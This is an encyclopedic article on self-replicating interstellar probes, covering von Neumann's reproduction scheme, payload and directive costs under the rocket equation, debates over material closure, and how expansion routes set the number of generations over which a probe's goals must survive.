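# Self-replicating interstellar probes and the preservation of their goals

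## What a self-replicating probe is

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. It flies to another star, mines a moon or an asteroid there, and builds more probes, which leave for further stars and do the same. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could reproduce. Nobody has built one. The idea appears in astronautics, in the argument over why astronomers see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, and in work on what humanity's descendants might do with the galaxy.

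Whoever launches such a probe has to decide whether it should do anything besides spread. The simplest design makes copies, sends them to other stars, and leaves behind only the mines and factories needed for copying. A more ambitious one could also survey the planets at each star, or keep the local matter and energy available for people who will arrive much later.

This decision matters more than it would for an ordinary spacecraft because the designer makes it only once. An agency that sends out conventional probes can change the plans between launches. With self-replicating probes, the launching civilisation builds only the first few, and machines build the rest from the same plans. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates that exploring the whole galaxy would take roughly as many replications as it has stars,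 about 100 billion, and adds that the probes could carry on even if the society that sent them had died out. If the copying held, probes at some 100 billion sites would carry every instruction the designer included and lack any the designer forgot, unless somebody managed to send the missing ones later.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann's work on self-replication addressed a puzzle about complexity, not spacecraft. He discussed it in his Hixon Symposium lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1948), and in a further series of lectures from 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over evolutionary history their descendants have become more complex. Yet a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general a machine that makes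 another must contain a complete description of it as well as rules for assembling it. By that reasoning, when machines build machines, each generation should be simpler than the last.

To settle the matter, von Neumann looked for an explicit design. He imagined a large container in which an unlimited supply of simple parts floats around. About a dozen kinds are enough, including switching elements that pass signals along, rigid girders, a "muscle" that contracts, and organs that weld parts together or cut them apart. A machine in the container catches parts that bump into it and joins them together. The model leaves out fuel and energy, which von Neumann meant to return to, and assumes a supply of finished parts, which no probe could count on. Neither simplification affects the logic of reproduction.

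The design has three working units. The constructor, A, builds any machine whose description someone feeds into it. The copier, B, duplicates any description and does nothing else with it; von Neumann compared it to a device that reads one punched tape and punches an identical one. The controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order, joins the new description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X, in the form of a long chain of parts that encodes ones and zeros. Now give the three units a description of themselves. In the 1949 version, reproduction runs as follows:

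1. The parent starts as (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. B makes two copies of the description out of the one, which gives (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
3. A reads one of the copies, uses it up in the process, and builds what it describes. There are now two machines and one description: (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
4. C attaches the remaining description to the new machine and releases it.

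The parent ends up without plans and cannot reproduce again. According to an editor's note in the 1966 book, having B make three copies solves this. In the 1948 version, A builds first, B copies afterwards, and the parent keeps its original plans. A probe needs one of these variants to launch many offspring from one site.

Self-replication depends on using the description twice. A interprets it as a set of instructions, and B copies it mark by mark without interpreting it. Without the second use there would be a regress, since a machine containing a full plan of itself would need a plan of the plan, and so on. Von Neumann made the difficulty concrete in a later model built on a grid of square cells. In that model, a machine that fits into a rectangle of α by β cells needs a description at least 2αβ + 12 cells long, so the description cannot fit inside the machine. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar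 Probe* (Freitas, 1980) cites a case with a box of 80 by 400 cells and a tail of coded instructions 150,000 cells long. The description φ(A + B + C) avoids the regress by covering only the three units and not itself, and B copies it separately. The argument is not circular, because von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any X before he substituted the three units for X.

Von Neumann preferred copying from a stored description to copying the machine directly, because a copier would have to probe each part to learn its state, and probing a live machine sets off reactions that change it. Reading a description does not change it. A stored description is not strictly necessary, however. Freitas mentions schemes by Richard Laing in which one part of a machine inspects another part while that part is inactive. Offspring built from a stored description do not inherit wear and tear from the parent's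 body, but they do inherit anything in the description, including content that has no role in reproduction.

### The extra product

Suppose, then, that the description covers A, B and C plus some further machine F. In the notation above:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + F) → (A + B + C + F) + φ(A + B + C + F)

The constructor builds F along with the next copy and gives that copy the plans for both, so every later generation also makes F. Von Neumann compared this to a gene that reproduces and also leads to the production of an enzyme. For an interstellar probe, F represents the payload, which could be a telescope, a transmitter, or anything else the constructor can build.

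In von Neumann's scheme, adding F to give the machine a purpose requires no new kind of machinery, because A already builds whatever someone describes to it and B already copies whatever it receives. It does require a longer description, plus the parts and time that F itself takes. But the copying does not protect that purpose. Nothing in A, B or C relies on F, so a machine with a garbled F still reproduces, and its descendants inherit the garbled version.

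The version with F seems to have been the one von Neumann cared about. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, traces his interest in a universal constructor, one that can build any machine it has a description for, to his wish for machines that would do arbitrary useful tasks as well as reproduce. Replication alone requires much less. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) credits Langton with showing that a machine can reproduce without being a universal constructor, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a description of universality as "absurdly overkill" for the purpose. A designer who only wanted the machines to spread could reduce the constructor to one that makes only its own parts.

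### From messengers to other galaxies

The idea of an interstellar probe arose separately. *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (Bracewell, 1960) appeared when searches for alien radio signals were just beginning, and suggested that an advanced society might send a physical messenger instead. As Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, describes it, the probe would arrive in a planetary system, listen for radio transmissions and repeat them back to their source to show the inhabitants that something was there. Once they answered, it would begin its message. Bracewell's probe has a purpose but does not replicate, so its sender has to build a new one for every star.

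Freitas and Merkle credit Michael Arbib with making, in 1974, the first proposal of self-replicating probes in the scientific literature. In the passage they reproduce, Arbib already worries about inheritance, asking, "What if they start to mutate?" Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that von Neumann ever connected his machines with interstellar travel, so they dislike the name "von Neumann probe."

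Freitas published the first detailed engineering study in 1980. He took the plans for Daedalus, a fusion-powered craft that members of the British Interplanetary Society had designed to fly past Barnard's star, and worked out what it would need to stop there and build a copy of itself. Each cycle would take about 1,000 years. The probe would also carry smaller craft to survey planets and look for life, and it could eventually send out messengers like Bracewell's. In a companion paper, *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) concluded that reproducing probes outperform single-use messengers in searches of more than 1,000 stars at distances beyond 100 light years.

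Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, used the same machines to argue that there are no other advanced civilisations. Such a civilisation could build the probes, he reasoned, and would have to pay for only a few, since the rest would come at no further expense. The probes should therefore have filled the galaxy long ago, but none are here. Carl Sagan and William Newman soon disputed his conclusion. Tipler did remark that a probe could put a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across in orbit around an inhabited planet, but payloads hardly matter to his argument, which requires only that probes arrive and that somebody notice them.

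The purpose of the probes matters much more when humans launch them. The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman are among those who turned to humanity's own expansion. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) start from the puzzle of why we see no aliens, as Tipler did, but they treat humanity as the civilisation launching the probes and consider targets far beyond the Milky Way. The title refers to their estimate that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to start settling every galaxy within reach.

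### The parts of a probe and the shape of an expansion

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the *replicator*, the part that arrives and copies itself, from the *probe*, the whole launched object, including the replicator, rockets and other equipment. The distinction is useful because the two can differ enormously in mass. Like Tipler, they also call the replicator the "payload", since it is what the rocket delivers. To make it easier to discuss a probe's purposes, *payload* here means anything the probe carries beyond what it needs to travel and replicate, which corresponds to von Neumann's F. A *pure replicator* has no payload in this sense, and its only effect is to make and send more probes.

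A payload can be hardware, or it can be a *directive*, a stored instruction about what the probe should do with the resources it controls, now or later. A simple directive might be to stop launching once every nearby star has a probe, and then wait. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of the history already mentioned, quotes a passage from Tipler's paper in which he observed that a universal constructor cannot really become obsolete, because its owners can radio it the plans for new devices after it arrives. Such a probe could leave home with almost no purpose on board, but it would still need a directive to listen and some rule about whose signals to obey.

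A *generation* is one round of copying, counted along a line of descent from the first probe, and *fan-out* is the number of destinations one site launches probes to. The *frontier* is the outer edge of the settled region. Far behind it, every neighbouring star already has a probe, so a pure replicator has nothing left to do, but a probe with a directive to carry out later may only be starting on it. The *reachable universe* is the set of galaxies that a probe launched now could eventually reach. Cosmic expansion carries more distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch.

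### Three senses of "goal"

Writers on the subject speak freely of what probes want or aim at, and the words can refer to quite different things.

A probe's goal may be a fixed instruction, such as "build one telescope at each star, then launch four probes". Von Neumann's machines have only goals of this kind. The probe can follow the steps without understanding what a telescope is for. To check whether such a goal has survived a thousand generations, an engineer would compare the original instruction with the latest copy and confirm that the machine still executes it.

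The goal may also be a criterion to optimise. The probe then scores possible outcomes and chooses the action it expects to score best. With the criterion "learn as much as possible about life", it might build a telescope at one star and a submarine at the next, and skip a third star. Such a probe has to understand its surroundings, and Wiley expects advanced probes to match or exceed human intellect. Perfect copying is no longer enough to show that the goal has survived, because two probes could hold the same criterion and behave differently if they had come to classify different things as alive.

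In the last sense, nobody puts the goal there. Freitas points out that if copies are imperfect, the probes with the most accurate duplication and the most reliable inspection robots should leave the most working descendants. After enough generations, the population would look as though it had been striving for accuracy, much as bacteria look as though they strive to multiply, even if none of the machines contained an instruction or criterion about accuracy. Freitas expected little such evolution during the first sweep across the galaxy because there would be too few generations.

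In a pure replicator, the three senses can coincide. It is instructed to copy itself, copying would score highest on a criterion that counted copies, and selection favours whatever copies best. The three can differ if the probe must also build a payload, such as a telescope. Building a telescope takes time and metal that could have gone into another probe, so wherever selection operates, it will tend to favour lineages that leave the telescope out.

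## What a probe must carry, and what a payload adds

How much of a burden a telescope or an archive is to a probe depends mostly on how heavy the probe is without it. Published estimates of the replicator's mass range from 30 grams to several hundred tonnes. Ten grams of equipment would add a third to the mass of the lightest but make no practical difference to the heaviest.

### Replicators from 500 tonnes to 30 grams

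The high estimate of a probe's mass comes from Freitas's 1980 study. His ship delivers about 1,000 tonnes to the target star and lands roughly half of it on a small moon of a gas giant. Most of the landed mass is a 443-tonne package called SEED, which contains miners, chemical refineries, computers and other robots. Repair robots and a power supply bring the total to about 500 tonnes, the figure later writers usually give.

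Copying takes place in two stages. For 500 years SEED builds more machinery like itself, growing by 1.3% a year, until it has become a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory then needs another 500 years to build one new ship. SEED builds the factory first because it would need 390,000 years to build a ship on its own. Fully fuelled, the ship weighs 10.7 million tonnes, and over nine-tenths of that is helium-3 and deuterium, which balloon-borne plants extract from the gas giant's atmosphere. The two stages make up the 1,000-year cycle, although Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 when they cite the design. If SEED grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, the factory could build three ships every two years.

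The pace is slow partly because Freitas assumed only a tenfold improvement on the technology of his day and, as he and Merkle note, ignored nanotechnology. He also did not match the ship's materials to what a distant moon is likely to contain. He took the materials for a little under half of the ship's mass without fuel from the Daedalus report, and estimated the rest from what American industry consumes. The factory has to refine 3,860 kilograms of ore every second, and molybdenum accounts for about two-thirds of that because the ship uses a lot of it and the moon contains very little. Freitas thought that a design based on more common elements could cut the ship's mass or its copying time by a factor of ten or more.

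Armstrong and Sandberg base their estimate for a far smaller machine on organisms. An *E. coli* bacterium weighs 5 × 10⁻¹³ grams, the smallest plant seed about a millionth of a gram, and the smallest acorn about a gram. They describe an acorn as essentially a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns, and they assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that nature does. They add some mass for an artificial intelligence and manipulator arms and settle on 30 grams. There is a theoretical design for a much smaller machine, a molecular assembler of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, but they treat it only as a lower limit because there is no known engineering path to it.

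The 30-gram replicator is an assumption, and nobody has drawn up a parts list for it. An acorn shows that a gram of matter can direct the growth of an oak, but it grows in soil, with air and liquid water, none of which a replicator on an asteroid would have. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that the setting is harsher and reply that their machine would have lasers and a knowledge of chemistry, which plants lack. They also repeat their calculations with the 500-tonne figure as an alternative, which is prudent because it is about 17 million times larger.

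Smaller machines might also copy themselves faster. Osmanov (2020), in *On a spectral pattern of the Von-Neumann probes*, considers tiny probes that sweep up gas as they fly through an interstellar cloud at 1% of the speed of light. A spherical probe collects matter in proportion to its cross-section, and so to the square of its radius, but a copy requires matter in proportion to the probe's volume, and so to the cube. The time to collect enough for one copy is therefore proportional to the radius, and is several years for Osmanov's probes. However, the calculation counts hydrogen as building material, so it gives the time to gather a probe's mass and leaves out the work of turning hydrogen into a probe.

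### Closure: making every part

A machine's *closure* is the share of its own parts that it can make from local material. A machine with 90% closure has to get the remaining tenth of each copy, its "vitamins", from elsewhere. The best-known design of this kind is a self-replicating lunar factory from a NASA summer study, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). According to *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026), the study assumed closure of roughly 90 to 96%, with the rest coming from Earth. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a small spacecraft that would copy 70% of its mass and bring its microchips with it.

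Earth could send vitamins, the parts a replicator cannot make for itself, to the Moon much more easily than to another star. If a 443-tonne replicator can make all but 4% of its own mass, each copy needs about 18 tonnes of imported parts, and 100 billion copies, enough for the whole galaxy, need 1.8 trillion tonnes. The first probe would have to carry all of it and divide it among its descendants. One reader of Marinko's article accepted this constraint and suggested that the supply of electronics might limit how many times a probe could replicate. The reader also proposed "mother-factories" that would travel from star to star and leave non-replicating probes behind. A lineage meant to fill a galaxy, though, needs practically 100% closure.

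Marinko, who has spent his career in metallurgy and process engineering, doubts that anyone knows how to build a self-replicating probe. His main opponent, the engineer Alex Ellery, argues in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) that humans are already developing the technology. The two disagree over specific industrial steps.

Marinko argues that mining ore is easy but concentrating the useful elements is hard. Processing plants on Earth let heavy particles settle under gravity, float minerals in water or burn things in air, but an asteroid has no air, no liquid water and hardly any gravity. Magnetic and electrostatic separation might replace these methods, but nobody has demonstrated either in microgravity on an industrial scale, and both work poorly on fine, clinging dust. Ellery (2025) partly answers this objection in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar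 System*. He would base the factory on a large moon, where gravity helps with handling material and the machines do not have to collect resources from many different orbits. For metal-rich asteroids he proposes the carbonyl process, in which carbon monoxide combines with nickel at 55 °C, and with iron at 175 °C under pressure, to form gases that distillation can separate. Reversing the reactions yields metal more than 99% pure.

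Furnaces are harder because they need a heat-resistant lining, and making the lining takes a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that works through this loop as a process flowsheet for a site with no atmosphere to vent into and no water to spare. The carbonyl process avoids the problem for part of the metal supply because it runs at low temperatures, but one of Ellery's routes to silicon requires 1,600 °C.

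Marinko also raises the problem of electrical insulation, which on Earth is almost entirely plastic and depends on a petrochemical industry. This looks like the easiest of his problems to solve. Ellery suggests silicone plastics, made from silicon and a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and porcelain insulators made from clay. Readers of Marinko's article added that some meteorites are 3 to 5% organic material. Marinko warns that ceramics are brittle, heavy and hard to apply to fine wires, which is still a problem for porcelain but much less of one for silicone.

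Semiconductors are harder to make because a chip factory draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Marinko suspects that shrinking one to fit into a seed of 500 kilograms, or even the 100 tonnes of the lunar design, "may be the entire problem." Freitas had already found that, at the production rates he assumed, the robots that make electronics would weigh more than the whole of SEED. He therefore proposed that general-purpose robots multiply for 267 years and then rearrange their modules into electronics plants, which assumes that the modules can do both jobs. Ellery would replace conventional chips with neural-network circuits that a 3D printer could make from much the same materials as electric motors. His group has printed the motors, and according to *Cosmic Clue*, a newsletter article about his work, the group has also extracted aluminium from simulated lunar soil and printed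 working hardware from it. In his 2022 abstract, Ellery claims only to have identified a way to print the circuits.

Finally, machines age, and the longest relevant experience is Voyager's, at about 50 years. Marinko considers voyages of tens of thousands of years. Freitas's faster ship, travelling at 12% of the speed of light, would reach Barnard's star in about half a century, but its factory would then have to work for 1,000 years. He allows 154,000 tonnes of spare parts and repair shops to keep the 346,000-tonne factory running for the last 500 of those years. Flights between galaxies would last millions or billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg think that contents able to stay inert for an interstellar trip could probably do so for a longer one. This inference is weak, because radiation damage and the slow diffusion of atoms through solder joints continue in a machine that is switched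 off.

"Imminent" therefore seems too strong. Printing a motor and extracting aluminium are real progress, but closure requires every step to work with the products of the others, and nobody has shown that. Marinko does not claim that physics forbids replication, and he asks his critics to prove him wrong with a flowsheet.

The dispute affects pure replicators and probes with a payload about equally, since both need full closure. Full closure also narrows the difference between them. A machine that can make its own computers, motors, sensors and furnaces can already make most of what a telescope needs, so the probe can carry the telescope as a set of plans.

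### The price of extra mass

Some payloads do have to travel as mass, and the main cost of mass is in stopping. Armstrong and Sandberg leave the launching to fixed machinery at home, such as a coilgun, a long electromagnetic gun. The probe has to bring its own means of braking, and they assume a rocket. The relativistic rocket equation gives the speed *v* from which it can brake to rest:

v = c tanh[(Isp/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

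Here *m₀* is the mass at launch, *m₁* the mass that arrives, and *Isp/c* the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That last number depends on how much of the fuel's mass the reaction turns into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg arrive at 0.0397 for nuclear fission, 0.0843 for fusion and 0.567 for antimatter. A 30-gram replicator then needs the following launch masses:

| Speed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
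|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.079 kg | 20.2 kg | 31.1 t |
| 0.8c | 0.208 kg | 13.6 t | 32 million t |
| 0.99c | 3.2 kg | 1.28 billion t | 2.9 × 10²⁴ t |

The last entry is heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each fuel with a speed it can achieve: fission with half the speed of light, fusion with 0.8c and antimatter with 0.99c. Launch mass is proportional to arriving mass, so a 500-tonne replicator using fusion rockets at 0.8c would need a launch mass of about 227 million tonnes.

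Now add a payload. Suppose it increases the arriving mass by a fraction *e*, from *m₁* to *m₁*(1 + *e*), while the launch mass stays the same, so that the payload takes the place of fuel. The equation becomes:

v/c = tanh[(Isp/c) ln(m₀/m₁) − (Isp/c) ln(1 + e)]

When *e* is small, ln(1 + *e*) is very nearly *e*. The slope of tanh *x* is 1 − tanh² *x*, which here equals 1 − *v*²/*c*². In units of *c*, the probe therefore loses a speed of about:

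(1 − v²/c²)(Isp/c)e

A payload of 1%, or 0.3 grams, slows the fusion probe from 0.8c to 0.7997c, a loss of about 0.0003c (0.36 × 0.0843 × 0.01). The same payload slows the antimatter probe, which travels at 0.99c, by about 0.0001c. A payload of one part in a trillion slows the fusion probe by 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ c, or about a hundredth of a millimetre per second.

The payload reduces the rocket's speed only slightly because speed depends on the logarithm of the mass ratio. For the same reason, reaching high speeds takes enormous amounts of fuel. Keeping the speed at exactly 0.8c would require launching 1% more mass, or 136 extra kilograms to deliver 0.3 grams.

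A payload that slows a probe even slightly reduces the number of galaxies it can reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 0.8c can reach 762 million galaxies and probes launched at 0.99c can reach 4.13 billion. Interpolating between their figures suggests that 0.3 grams of payload would put between one and three million galaxies out of reach of the fusion probe. That is less than half a per cent of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, and the launching civilisation would have to decide whether the payload makes the remaining galaxies at least that much more valuable.

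A payload that widens the probe also increases the number of probes that must be launched. At these speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so the launcher sends several to each galaxy, and the number needed grows exponentially with the probe's cross-section. For a cross-section of one square centimetre at 0.99c, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must leave for one to arrive at the farthest galaxies. Increasing the cross-section by 1% raises that number by about 3.5%, and doubling it raises the number to more than 900. A dense payload that fits inside the probe's existing outline avoids this increase.

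A better design would reduce both penalties. Armstrong and Sandberg mention shields that fly ahead of the probe and magnetic sails that brake against a galaxy's magnetic field, but leave both out to keep their assumptions conservative. A probe that could stop without fuel would not be limited by the rocket equation.

### What different payloads weigh

A probe's directive can weigh almost nothing because it is information. Experimenters have stored data in DNA at 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. The densest storage Armstrong and Sandberg can reasonably imagine is 5 × 10²² bits per gram, in a diamond that uses two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros. They suggest 100 terabytes for a human mind, based on the number of connections in a brain. A human genome takes about 6 billion bits, at two bits for each of its 3.1 billion letters.

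The table applies the DNA density to several payloads for the 30-gram fusion probe, which travels at 0.8c without a payload. The launch mass is 13.6 tonnes in every case.

| Payload | Mass | Speed with payload |
|---|---|---|
| Directive of one gigabyte | 13 trillionths of a gram | 0.8c, less about 10⁻¹⁴ c |
| Genomes of eight billion people | 0.08 g | 0.7999c |
| Equipment weighing 1% of the replicator | 0.3 g | 0.7997c |
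| One million minds | 1.3 g | 0.7987c |
| Eight billion minds | 10.7 kg | 0.54c |

The directive weighs about as much as 27 *E. coli* bacteria. Adding an archive of everybody's genome is still a minor burden. An archive of everybody's mind, however, would weigh more than 300 times as much as the replicator. Diamond storage would reduce that archive to 128 grams and bring the probe's speed back up to 0.74c. A launcher who wanted to send whole populations might do better to wait until a first wave of probes had built somewhere to put them, then send them by radio or on slower ships.

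An order to obey later messages is an attractive payload because it is short and the probe can build the receiving antenna after it arrives. Nearly all of the burden falls on whoever has to keep transmitting. If the transmissions stop, the probe has only the fallback its designer included, if any.

Carried equipment requires a lot of fuel and construction time by comparison, at least in the one detailed design. Freitas's ship brings 1,000 tonnes to its destination, including 100 tonnes of small exploratory craft and 100 tonnes of sensing and communications gear. Each arriving tonne requires about 10,700 tonnes at launch, so this equipment adds more than two million tonnes to every ship, mostly fuel. Since the factory builds ships at a steady rate, leaving the equipment out would shorten each 1,000-year generation by roughly a century. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the ship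 needs some of the sensors to choose a moon.

Freitas also has SEED build survey craft after landing, so the probe carries only their plans, as data. A full description of the ship and factory takes about 9 × 10¹² bits, and six copies on 1980 magnetic storage would weigh 54 tonnes. In DNA, each copy would weigh about 15 billionths of a gram. Ellery's probes also leave their most ambitious tasks, such as building large space habitats, until after they have surveyed the system, secured a base and replicated.

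### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that, because directives are small, a civilisation with worthwhile aims could expand almost as fast as one that cared only about expansion. He imagined two civilisations that start out near each other at about the same time, with the rest of the reachable universe empty. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with happy and rewarding lives. The Locusts want only to spread as quickly as possible. If the extra purpose slowed the Eudaimonians, the Locusts might take nearly everything.

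Shulman argues that any fast probe, whoever sends it, needs an artificial intelligence and large stores of astronomical and technical knowledge to navigate across enormous distances and build factories from unfamiliar material. He guesses that this comes to many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), which even the Locusts must carry.

Next, he supposes that a directive to produce welfare later would add very little to that store, perhaps one part in a billion. For a store of one exabyte, the directive would be one gigabyte. The directive could specify what the probes should eventually optimise, or tell them to follow orders that travel behind the frontier.

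Shulman then suggests that data is a small share of the probe's mass, because the equipment for construction, navigation and protection against impacts could weigh orders of magnitude more. If that equipment weighs a thousand times as much as the data, the directive adds about a trillionth to the probe's mass. He assumes that it also slows the probe by about a trillionth, so the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years. Chance differences in the distances between stars, or a single meteorite strike, would matter far more.

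Shulman's premise about mass looks wrong because it does not fit the published designs, but his conclusion survives. In Freitas's SEED, memory is 12% of the mass, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow up to a few grams of data in a 30-gram replicator, or around a tenth. With data at a tenth of the mass, the directive's share rises from a trillionth to a ten-billionth. If speed fell in the same proportion, the Eudaimonians would be one light year behind. But under the rocket equation, a fusion probe at 0.8c loses only about 0.04% of its speed for each 1% it gains in mass, which reduces the lag to 0.04 light year.

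In an infinite universe, even a tiny lag per light year would add up, and the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take everything beyond. In Shulman's example, the two civilisations start ten light years apart. If the slower probes have a speed penalty of one part in a trillion, the faster civilisation, the Locusts, would have to travel ten trillion light years to close the gap. Cosmic expansion limits any probe to a few billion light years, so the Locusts could not catch up.

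But the finite size of the universe keeps the lag small only for very light payloads. If the Eudaimonians carried equipment that weighed 1% of the replicator, they would fall ten light years behind after about 26,000 light years, before most of their probes had left the galaxy. After ten billion light years, they would be nearly four million light years behind. Delays on the ground are just as dangerous. A fusion probe that pauses for one year to build something for its own purposes loses 0.8 light year, 80 times the lag that Shulman calculated for the whole journey. His Eudaimonians avoid such delays by waiting until they have spread before using resources for their own purposes.

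One objection in the comments beneath Shulman's argument was that rich and varied lives are probably harder to specify than hedonium, a name for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and that carrying the longer specification would put a probe at a greater disadvantage. That disadvantage is negligible. With DNA storage, the 30-gram fusion probe could carry a directive of about 60 terabytes before its lag over ten billion light years reached ten light years, the initial distance between the civilisations. A heavier replicator could carry far more. The difficulty is knowing what to write in the directive, since designers may not know what a good life is for beings unlike themselves. They could postpone the question by telling the probes to wait for later orders.

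The same commenter argued that such lives would be a less efficient use of resources, that the new populations might evolve in directions nobody wanted, and that defending settled systems could consume whatever the probes had gained. These problems reduce what the directive achieves at each star, but they don't slow the probes if they carry out the directive only after they finish spreading. The Eudaimonians could therefore match the Locusts in territory and still produce much less welfare than one would expect from their share of it. On defence, Shulman replied that interstellar distances are very large, and that settlers who feared an attack could quickly use up their resources on computation. They would then give up the greater amount of computation possible if they could wait trillions of years for the universe to cool.

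## Routes of expansion and the number of generations

A directive has to survive every round of copying between the first probe and the last, however little it weighs. In each round, the directive can mutate, and lineages that spread faster can crowd out the others. The number of rounds depends mainly on the route the probes take.

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so probes that travel 10 light years per generation need about 10,000 generations to cross it. Crossing ten billion light years in the same way would take a billion generations. If the first civilisation instead launches a probe directly at every galaxy, and each arriving probe launches others at every star there, no line of descent needs more than two or three generations.

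A billion generations is an upper limit, because a probe would find hardly any stars to stop at between galaxies. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) assumes one galaxy per 100 cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years), which puts neighbouring galaxies about 15 million light years apart. A line of probes would then pass through about 660 galaxies in ten billion light years. That would take about 660 generations if each probe launches the next one straight to another galaxy, and about 7 million if the line first crosses every galaxy in 10-light-year hops.

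### Short hops

The time lost at each stop depends on how long the probe takes to build its successors. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, works out a scheme for the Milky Way with probes that fly at 1% of the speed of light and spend 1,000 years building a factory and launching the next generation. If *v* is the probe's speed, *T* the time spent building and *h* the length of a hop, the frontier advances at:

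v / (1 + vT/h)

Barlow sets the longest hop at 100 light years and expects more than 90% of probes to survive that distance. With hops of this length, the frontier moves at 10/11 of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about ten million years and 1,000 generations. With 10-light-year hops, it would move at only half their speed.

Faster engines do little to speed up expansion if probes stop often to replicate. At half the speed of light, a 10-light-year hop takes 20 years, but building new probes still takes 1,000, so the frontier advances at about 1% of the speed of light. That is only twice as fast as with Barlow's probes, which fly at a fiftieth of the speed. A civilisation with fast probes therefore has a reason to choose long hops, unless its probes can also build quickly.

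Probes have plenty of time to spread through one galaxy by either route. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Michael Hart estimated in 1975 that probes flying at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the Milky Way in 650,000 years, or two million at most, including a pause after each hop. The galaxy is thousands of times older than either figure.

Short hops also have advantages. Colonies 100 light years apart can communicate by radio, and Barlow wants each one to report to its parent and receive revised instructions. A probe can also gain speed by swinging past stars. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) simulated powered flight to the nearest star, slingshot flight to the nearest star, and slingshot flight to whichever star gave the biggest boost. Slingshot flight to the nearest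 star explored the region fastest.

Short hops limit how far probes can spread if copies deteriorate. In a toy model from *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), accumulated errors disable the probes after 45 generations, so with 5-light-year hops they would get only 225 light years. With 100-light-year hops they would get 4,500 light years, still less than a twentieth of the way across the galaxy.

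### Launching at every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes from one solar system directly to every galaxy they can reach, instead of spreading in short hops from star to star. A coasting probe uses no fuel, so reaching a distant galaxy takes hardly more energy than reaching a near one, though it means a longer wait and more exposure to dust. Short hops would waste time while cosmic expansion carried galaxies out of reach.

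In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines set up one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the electricity to mine the planet. A tenth of the power goes to launching material into space, where it becomes solar collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back to the mines. Each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. Because new collectors speed up the mining, growth is exponential, and Mercury is used up in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the planet's material is usable. Spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, that half comes to nearly 4 kilograms per square metre, or a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which they think is ample.

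The collectors then power the launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that half of that power goes into the probes' kinetic energy. They allow for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 0.99c, where dust is more dangerous. The last two columns of the table show how long the launches would take if they used all the power.

| Braking rocket | Speed | Galaxies | Probes | 30-gram replicator | 500-tonne replicator |
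|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion case. Five-sixths of the sunlight is lost on the way, so only about one hour of the Sun's output reaches the probes. The probes without rockets rely on cosmic expansion to slow them down, which works only for trips to the most distant galaxies.

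A probe that reaches a galaxy builds another swarm of collectors and launches probes to all the stars there almost simultaneously. Starting from the first solar system, probes therefore reach every star within two generations, or three if a probe needs a stopping point on the way.

Even 11,400 years is very short by cosmic standards, but the figures for the 500-tonne replicator cover only energy. The fission version would also need about 10²⁰ kilograms of uranium. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly 40,000 times too little. A civilisation limited to heavy replicators and fission rockets could not carry out this plan in one round of launches and would have to send probes to fewer galaxies, then have those probes launch the rest, adding generations.

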